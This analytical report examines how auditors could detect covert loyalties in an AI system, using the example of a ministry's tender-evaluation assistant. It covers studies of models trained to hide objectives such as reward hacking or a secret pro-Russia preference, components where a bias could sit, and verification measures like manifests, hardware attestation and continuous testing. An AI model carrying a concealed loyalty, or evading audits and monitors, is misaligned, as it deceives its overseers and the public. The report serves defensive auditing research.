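Testing how a model behaves requires a context and some way of choosing tokens, so a behavioural audit tests the weights together with the auditor's own prompt and software. A clean result covers the weights only in the settings the auditor tried, which may not include the ministry's.

Within those limits, access to the weights and the training data can be very useful. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, meaning getting a high score from the training process by exploiting its flaws. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three that could examine the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The experiment was small, with four teams and one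 model, but the result supports giving auditors access to the weights and the training data.

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. One of the behaviours was a "secret loyalty", a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then had up to ten guesses at what it was hiding.

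| Investigator's tools | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from the auditing agent Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that read or altered the models' internal values did worse than the best tool in the table. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it for models with stronger training against confessing. For the most difficult group, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

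These results do not necessarily conflict with the auditing game, where the team without access to the weights failed. The most successful tool in AuditBench has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which a customer of a chat product normally cannot do. The winning teams in the game also had the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the internal tools. Still, an auditor who finds nothing in the weights may have missed something.

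Most checks still concentrate on the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They screened 4,259 documents from searches in late 2024 and found just 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts work together. About two thirds of those proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Aviation has had such audits since the 1960s and works on the principle that system-level faults need system-level tests.

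### Who changes the other parts, and when?

Anthropic made its three changes to Claude Code within about six weeks, and none of them altered the weights. Each affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Although Anthropic had full access to its own product and nobody was trying to hide the problems, its internal tests did not reproduce them at first. The bug had passed human and automated code review, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause.

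The ministry's assistant would be harder to investigate because several companies supply it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each company usually sees and controls only its own components. Publishing the weights does not solve this, since the software around an open model can remain private. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors mostly examine either the model alone or the finished product from the outside, and overlook the components in between.

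Weights can also change after an audit. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with results from August for the same 14 opening prompts, taken from SpiralBench, an earlier test by one of the co-authors. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the API model name was the same. The cause is unknown, but new weights would be an obvious explanation. A certificate for a model should therefore identify the exact weights file by its hash and lapse when the file changes.

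The table compares the places where a loyalty could reside. The column on upgrades is a judgement based on how each part works, since these studies did not measure it.

| Place | Who can write to it | How soon a change acts | Does it survive a model upgrade? | How readable is it? | Which check can see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | The developer's staff and, to a small extent, anyone who publishes text | Months later, in the next model | Only if the new model inherits the weights or the data | Hardly at all | Tests of the model; searches of the training data |
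| Fine-tuned weights | The developer or the contractor | Hours or days | Only if the new model inherits the weights or the data | Hardly at all | Tests of the model; comparison with the base model |
| Adapter | The contractor, or a stranger who shared the file | As soon as the software loads it | Rarely, because it fits one base model | Hardly at all | Tests with the adapter attached and detached |
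| System prompt | The AI company and the contractor | The next conversation | Yes, if the operator keeps it | Easily | Reading the complete context |
| Memory | The user, and software that summarises chats | The next conversation | Usually | Easily, with access to the account | Tests from users' own accounts |
| Retrieved documents and ranking | Records staff, search companies and publishers | Minutes to days | Yes | Documents easily; ranking rules only with access | Search logs and the index |
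| Input and output filters | The AI company or the contractor | The next request | Yes | Written rules easily; trained filters hardly | Comparing the text before and after each filter |
| Steering and logit changes | Whoever runs the model | The next request | Steering rarely; logit changes often | Settings easily; steering vectors hardly | Inspection of the serving code |
| Router | Whoever runs the service | The next request | Yes, with small adjustments | Written rules easily; trained routers hardly | Routing logs; tests from the affected accounts |
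| Tools and scaffold | Tool suppliers and the contractor | The next request or task | Yes | Easily, with access to the code | Code review; tests of the whole agent |

A covert loyalty outside the weights can survive a model upgrade. Suppose the ministry replaces its model twice a year and pays for a new audit of the weights each time. A loyalty in an adapter would probably disappear with the old model, but one in the search ranking or a supplier tool would remain even if every new model passed its audit.

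### The case for putting the weights first

How much a clean result is worth depends on how likely a loyalty is to be in the weights rather than somewhere else. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial estimate of the chance that the assistant has a covert loyalty, $w$ the chance that such a loyalty is in the weights, and $s$ the chance that the audit finds it if it is there. If the loyalty can be in only one place and the audit raises no false alarms, the chance of a loyalty after a clean result is

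$$P(\text{loyalty}\mid\text{clean result})=\frac{p\,(1-ws)}{1-p\,ws}$$

Suppose the chance $p$ that a system has a covert loyalty is 10%, and the chance $s$ that an audit detects a loyalty in the weights is 80%. If 90% of loyalties are in the weights, a clean result reduces the risk to about 3%. If only 20% are, a clean result reduces it to 8.5%, and even an audit that detected every loyalty in the weights would leave it above 8%.

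Nobody knows the value of $w$, but there are reasons to think it is high for the most dangerous loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne rank the poisoning of pretraining and post-training data as the main ways to subvert a model, and give other methods lower priority because those are easier to detect. They describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned training examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. If loyalties in the weights are the hardest to find, auditors have a good reason to spend most of their effort on the weights.

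But this ranking compares ways of tampering with a model, such as setting many weights to zero, which Banerjee and Aarne consider easy to detect because performance would suddenly drop. It does not compare training data with search rankings or routers. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that someone could replace a legitimate model with a poisoned one, and recommend checksums and signed copies of the weights to prevent this. These measures verify which weights are running, but do not check them for a loyalty.

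Another reason to focus on the weights is that people can read a system prompt, though this reason is much weaker for the ministry's contractor than for a large AI company. At a large company, many employees may be able to read the main system prompt, so it seems implausible that someone could add a plain sentence favouring a principal to the live version and hide it from colleagues for long. The known changes to Grok's instructions came to light within hours or days, which gives this some support. At the contractor, perhaps three people can read the prompt, and one of them may have written the sentence.

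The strongest argument for starting with the weights is that a broad, strategic loyalty may require training. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for someone across many situations, without needing a trigger. A model might refuse a prompt that asked it to do this, but training could make it willing. It therefore seems right to examine the weights first when the concern is AI helping someone seize power. But a narrower loyalty, such as favouring one bidder in a tender, requires much less.

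### A disposition in the weights and a cue in the context

Even a loyalty that requires training may not reside entirely in the weights. Training can give the model a disposition, while something in the context determines when the model acts on that disposition or whom it helps.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The disposition was in the weights, but it was triggered by a cue in the user's message. The investigator rarely discovered the behaviour through ordinary chat. When one tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

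All the AuditBench models had also learned their behaviour while playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the researchers gave them that name in the system prompt during the audits. An auditor who ran the same weights with an empty prompt would have tested a different combination of weights and prompt. Changing the prompt can change behaviour a lot, as with the model whose preference for wolves mostly disappeared without the system prompt used in its training.

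The weights of the ministry's assistant might contain a preference for any firm described as an "established partner", and the contractor's prompt might describe Alder that way. An auditor who tested the weights with two plain bids would find no bias, and someone reading the prompt would see an ordinary business description. The cue could also be in an official's saved memory. The Princeton audit found that saved memory can slightly shift ChatGPT's political answers. Even knowing the cue may not be enough to find the loyalty. Auditors who knew the activating condition but not the principal found nothing in the models trained by Lamerton and Roger.

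At the other extreme, the weights may contain only the ordinary tendency to follow an operator's instructions, while the prompt supplies everything specific to Alder. An auditor would then be correct to find no loyalty in the weights. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the loyalty would belong to the system and not to the model.

An auditor can cover many of these cases by testing the weights with the context that officials receive, including the full prompt, saved memories and retrieved documents. If the assistant favours Alder under those conditions, the auditor then has to find out which parts are responsible.

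### Finding the faulty part by swapping

Suppose the complete assistant recommends Alder in 73% of comparisons between equally good bids, when a fair assistant would recommend it in 50%. The auditor has a clean replacement for each part, such as the original release of an open model and a neutral system prompt. The obvious method is to replace one part at a time and see whether the preference disappears.

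This works if one part is responsible, but it can mislead when two are. The invented figures below are the shares of answers that favour Alder in three cases.

| Weights | System prompt | Both parts needed | Either part enough | Each part adds some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Suspect | Clean | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| Clean | Suspect | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| Suspect | Suspect | 73% | 73% | 73% |

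If the preference needs both the prompt and the weights, replacing either one stops it. An auditor who replaced the prompt first might blame the prompt alone and leave the disposition in the weights, where a later prompt could activate it again. If either one is enough, the preference remains when only one is replaced, and an auditor who replaced each in turn might wrongly clear both.

All four rows are needed to tell these cases apart. Let $L_{11}$ be the share of answers favouring Alder when both parts are suspect, $L_{10}$ the share when only the weights are, $L_{01}$ the share when only the prompt is, and $L_{00}$ the share when neither is. The interaction between the parts is

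$$I=L_{11}-L_{10}-L_{01}+L_{00}$$

$I$ is +23 points if both parts are needed, −23 if either is enough, and about −1 if each adds some of the bias. Chance alone would typically move $I$ by about 10 points with 100 questions per row and about 5 with 400, so 400 questions are enough to distinguish the three cases fairly reliably.

Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. A system with ten parts has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of clean and suspect parts, which would take 409,600 questions at 400 each. An auditor can ask far fewer questions by replacing one part of the suspect system at a time with a clean one, then inserting each suspect part alone into a clean system. Including the fully clean and fully suspect systems, this takes 22 versions and 8,800 questions. Replacing a part shows whether the preference requires it, and inserting it shows whether it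 can produce the preference alone. These tests would still miss a preference that needed any two of three parts, so an auditor who found nothing would have to start testing pairs.

Anthropic used a simple form of this method on Claude Code's system prompt, removing lines to measure the effect of each. The line asking for shorter answers caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both models tested. But Anthropic reported that the line had harmed coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so its effect depended partly on the surrounding text.

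Neumann and Singh compare AI systems with several components to a blended soup, in which a cook may be unable to trace a bad taste to one ingredient. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a third sends a crisis plan to the model. The passing complaint leads to a formal workplace report, even though each component may have done what its designer intended.

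Swapping also requires suitable replacements. If the auditor replaces the ministry's model with another company's, the new model may itself be biased toward one of the firms, or may respond differently to the same prompt. The original release of the same model, if there is one, is a better control.

The auditor also needs permission to make the swaps. Wang and colleagues could change the prompt and a few settings through the API, but not the routers, filters or weights behind the chat products. They conclude that researchers without access to individual layers cannot tell whether a change in behaviour came from a new model, new instructions, another component or a combination. If the contractor gives the ministry's auditor only the finished assistant, the auditor can measure the 73% in the last row of the table but cannot fill in the other three rows.

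## How could an auditor check the whole running system?

Even if the auditor of the ministry's assistant never gets permission to swap its parts, the contractor could provide evidence of which files and settings were approved and whether the servers are running them. The ministry could also keep testing the answers its officials receive.

A single inspection would soon be out of date. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language-model applications, points out that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift.

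### A signed list of the parts

The auditor first needs a manifest, a list of every file and setting in the approved system with a hash of each. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and any edit changes the result completely. For example, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes those characters to ef537f25.

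Suppose the ministry approves the assistant on 1 March. On 9 March, a technician at the contractor changes one line of the system prompt from "Compare bids on price, quality and delivery record" to "Compare bids on price, quality, delivery record and partner status". The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Part | Hash on 1 March | Hash on 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4e1a… | 4e1a… |
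| Adapter | b802… | b802… |
| System prompt | 93c7… | 0bd2… |
| Tool definitions | 27f9… | 27f9… |
| Filters | c45d… | c45d… |
| Routing rules | 1a6e… | 1a6e… |
| Search settings | e930… | e930… |
| Serving code | 58bb… | 58bb… |
| Whole manifest | 6f58… | d17e… |

The last row is the hash of all the others joined end to end:

$$M = H\big(h_1\,\|\,h_2\,\|\cdots\|\,h_8\big)$$

The ministry can therefore check the whole system by comparing one value. If $M$ has changed, the auditor can use the individual rows to trace the change to the system prompt, then compare the two saved versions to find the new words. The auditor can then ask who wanted "partner status" and which firms have it.

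The contractor and the ministry each sign $M$ with a private key, and anyone with their public keys can confirm the signatures. The serving software should refuse to load a manifest that lacks either signature. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar controls for new models: more than one person authorises a release, someone independent confirms that the deployed model is the authorised one, and a log records who approved it, what tests they ran and how the model should behave. They also worry about someone swapping the system prompt, for instance to insert the password for a backdoor, so it makes sense to apply the same controls to prompts.

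How the contractor picks the second approver matters. Suppose six people can approve changes, and two want to help Alder. If one of the two proposes the edit and chooses the second approver, they can choose the other every time. If software picks the approver at random from the remaining five, it picks the accomplice only one time in five. Requiring a signature from the ministry is safer still, provided that the person signing reads the change.

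Each approved change goes into an append-only log, to which people can add entries but from which they cannot quietly remove any. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$e_n = H\big(e_{n-1}\,\|\,\text{change}_n\big)$$

Altering an old entry changes every later value, so anyone who has kept a recent $e_n$ will notice. A technician who adds a line in the morning and deletes it in the evening leaves two entries. The contractor could still keep one log for itself and another for inspectors, so the ministry and the auditor should compare their latest values.

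Calculating hashes takes very little compute. The main drawback is the delay while a second person reads the change, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that such friction discourages companies from adopting many of these controls. An urgent security fix would need a faster route, with a full review soon afterwards.

### Asking the hardware what it is running

A contractor could sign one manifest and run something else. If the contractor's own software checks the files against the manifest, it can report the approved hashes whatever is loaded. Attestation gives this job to a chip that the contractor cannot easily reprogram. The details vary between manufacturers, but it works roughly like this:

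1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs. It chains the hashes together, as in the log, so the final value depends on every piece.
3. The ministry's computer sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number, the final value and a public key for encrypting messages to this server.
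5. The ministry's computer checks the certificate and signature, and compares the final value with the approved one. The random number shows that the server is not replaying an old statement.
6. If everything matches, the computer encrypts the official's question so that only this server can read it.

Apple has used a system of this kind since 2024 for requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose software matches an entry in a public, append-only log can read it. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging its hash, so that researchers can inspect it. In the ministry's case, a delay that long could mean that nobody outside saw the code until after the contract had gone to Alder.

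Apple's design also makes it harder to treat selected people differently. A relay run by another company hides each user's internet address, and the credential sent with each request does not identify the user, so the software that distributes requests cannot send particular people to particular servers. A similar arrangement would make it hard to send only the 40 officials who evaluate road tenders to a biased server, though a loyal model could still recognise a tender from its text.

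Apple built the service to protect users' privacy, not to reveal favouritism, and its public log covers code. For the ministry's assistant, the evidence would also have to cover prompts, adapters, filters and routing rules. The contractor could do this by having the attested code check the signed manifest before loading any of them.

In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of every machine involved. Attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak users' data if compromised. Apple was still phasing in the full protections that summer. Google started more modestly with its own Private AI Compute, planning to add further attestation later. An outside auditor reviewed the design at launch, but a design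 review cannot establish what the servers run on a particular day.

Relying on a single vendor is risky. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a contractor with its own machines would have.

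Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only in their most demanding level of audit, which they thought might become feasible in late 2027. Attestation already works at scale in Apple's service, which was designed around it. The audit Brundage and colleagues describe is more ambitious because it would also have to rule out hidden systems elsewhere in the audited company.

### Linking an answer to a model

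Attestation describes a machine, while a dispute over a tender would concern one answer. The trusted hardware can connect the two by signing a receipt:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(M\,\|\,H(c)\,\|\,H(a)\,\|\,t\big)$$

Here $M$ is the manifest's hash, $c$ the complete context, $a$ the answer and $t$ the time. The official keeps the receipt. If the contractor later gives the auditor a context with the line about Alder removed, its hash will not match the receipt. The hardware has to sign after the output filter has run, or the receipt will cover an answer that the official never saw.

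An auditor can also check an answer without trusted hardware by running the text through the model again. With TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, the server saves a compressed fingerprint of some of the model's internal values as it generates the answer. The auditor feeds the same context and answer into a trusted copy of the weights and compares the fingerprints. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 6.5 kilobytes for an 800-token answer. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the existing tokens at once. But the auditor needs the weights, so for a closed model only the model's developer or someone it trusts could run this check.

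A zero-knowledge proof avoids that problem. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, and then proves that an answer came from those weights without revealing them. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports a system that could prove a computation by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for a chat, and leading models are much larger. But the ministry could wait for a proof when a tender takes weeks to decide, and it would need one only for the few answers that influence a contract.

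These methods would verify an answer from a model with a covert loyalty as readily as one from a fair model. They also cover only the model's computation, so the auditor still needs separate evidence about the search, the tools and the filters.

### Continuous tests from ordinary accounts

Of these checks, only testing from the officials' own accounts covers everything between the model and the screen. Statistical tests for substituted models can help, but the ministry mostly needs to know whether the assistant favours anyone and, if so, when that began.

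Suppose the ministry's software submits 50 new pairs of equally good bids a day through officials' accounts and randomly puts Alder's name on one bid in each pair. A fair assistant would pick Alder about 25 times a day. If the ministry investigates whenever the daily count reaches 36, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every two years. If an edit makes the assistant pick Alder 73% of the time, the ministry has about a 63% chance of noticing on the first day and an 86% chance within two days. An edit that lasted only an hour could still escape detection, so the ministry still needs the change log.

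The tests may create legal problems. Many services' terms forbid automated questions or accounts under false names, and a company can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers have also worried about the federal law against computer hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that researchers would not commit a crime under that law merely by breaking job sites' terms to test them for discrimination. The decision does not bind other courts or prevent a company from suing. Officials' accounts may also contain personal data and bidders' trade secrets, so even a friendly test needs rules about what the testers can read and keep.

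Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. As a customer, the ministry can more simply put a right to test in its contract. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, included such a right in a draft contract clause. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the June 2026 draft let the government run automated tests at any time without warning. The government had to reveal its test questions only if it used the results against the contractor.

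But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The model's developer may have no agreement with the ministry, and Pullin and colleagues note that some suppliers may not know they are supporting a government contract.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a file is the one people approved, not that the file is harmless. If the weights were already biased towards Alder on 1 March, the ministry's model will pass every later hash check and still be biased. People therefore have to test the model for loyalty before they sign the files, and repeat the tests when better methods appear.

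Some parts change too often for anyone to approve in advance. A manifest can fix the ranking weights and the list of permitted websites, but not what those websites will publish tomorrow. For live searches, users' memories and tools on someone else's servers, the contractor can only record what the model received each time. A router that learns continuously would have a new hash after every update, so the ministry could instead approve limits on what the router may do, such as a rule that all tender comparisons go to the same model.

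The people who control the approvals may be the problem. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Requiring two signatures achieves little if both signers report to the person who wants the change. Apple alone decides which software its devices will trust, even in its data-centre partnership with Google. The public log could expose a bad release by Apple but would not prevent it.

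Giving an outsider one of the signing keys would help. Brundage and colleagues also suggest, for their highest level of audit, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams that share nothing an insider could compromise. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers, so officials can use one model to check another's work. This would help the ministry against a loyalty in one developer's weights, but not against a loyalty in a search tool or scaffold that all the models share.

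Companies also have good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a filter's exact rules helps people evade them, and a prompt may contain commercial secrets. Hashes help because the contractor can publish a prompt's hash, show the text only to an inspector, and be unable to substitute a more innocent version later. If the prompt is short enough to guess, the contractor should add a random string before hashing it so that outsiders can't test their guesses against the hash. Brundage and colleagues describe similar arrangements in company mergers, where a separate team reads confidential files under strict conditions. They want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

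### What the rules cover in late 2026

In the United States, the closest rule is an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception makes the order partly a rule against hidden influence. The neutrality principle might not cover a preference for a road builder, because that preference is commercial, even if the truthfulness principle did.

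OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, explains how agencies should carry out the order. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary document about the model or system, resources for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about prompts, filters and any changes made by a reseller, but should avoid demanding the model's weights where possible. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

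GSA's clause turns such principles into contract terms. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA issued it as a departure from its regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the clause now in effect combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. Notice alone would do little to help the ministry find a covert loyalty if it could not compare the old and new models before the switch. The June draft also exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell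 & Moring, 2026). If that exemption survived GSA's later revisions, a contractor might use it to withhold a prompt.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, give companies that build on it the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. These duties fall on the model's developer, so a contractor that only writes a prompt and connects a search tool would generally not have them.

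The Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, including automatic logging. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, the main application date in the original Act. But the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of them, so a buyer should check which dates now apply. Tender evaluation is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the ministry's assistant would probably fall outside these duties.

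The table shows which parts of a system each framework mentions. The last column is a proposal with no legal force.

| Part | OMB guidance | GSA's June draft | EU duties for general-purpose models | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by others | Yes | Yes | Only if the change is large | Yes |
| System prompts | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
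| Filters | Yes | Only as "other configuration choices" | Not by name | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | Only through citations and sources | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| Routers | No | Only as "other configuration choices" | Not by name | Yes |
| Tools and agents | No | Yes, through records of their steps | Not by name | Yes |

Brundage and colleagues have the broadest list because they want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of a company's best-known product could be accurate and still miss a riskier version made for one customer. They propose four levels of assurance, with their own very uncertain cost estimates from January 2026. Their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon.

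| Level | Length | Cost | Feasible from | Ability to detect deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible | Very little |
| 2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Limited |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Most of it |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | Nearly all of it |

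Because a covert loyalty is a deliberate deception, only two of the audit levels might detect it reliably, and neither was yet feasible when the paper was written. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors would at least check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed.

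The proposal is also aimed at developers of leading models, so even a perfect audit of the company that made the ministry's model would not cover a prompt, adapter or search rule that the contractor added afterwards. The ministry would have to obtain the manifest, the logs and the right to test through its own contract.
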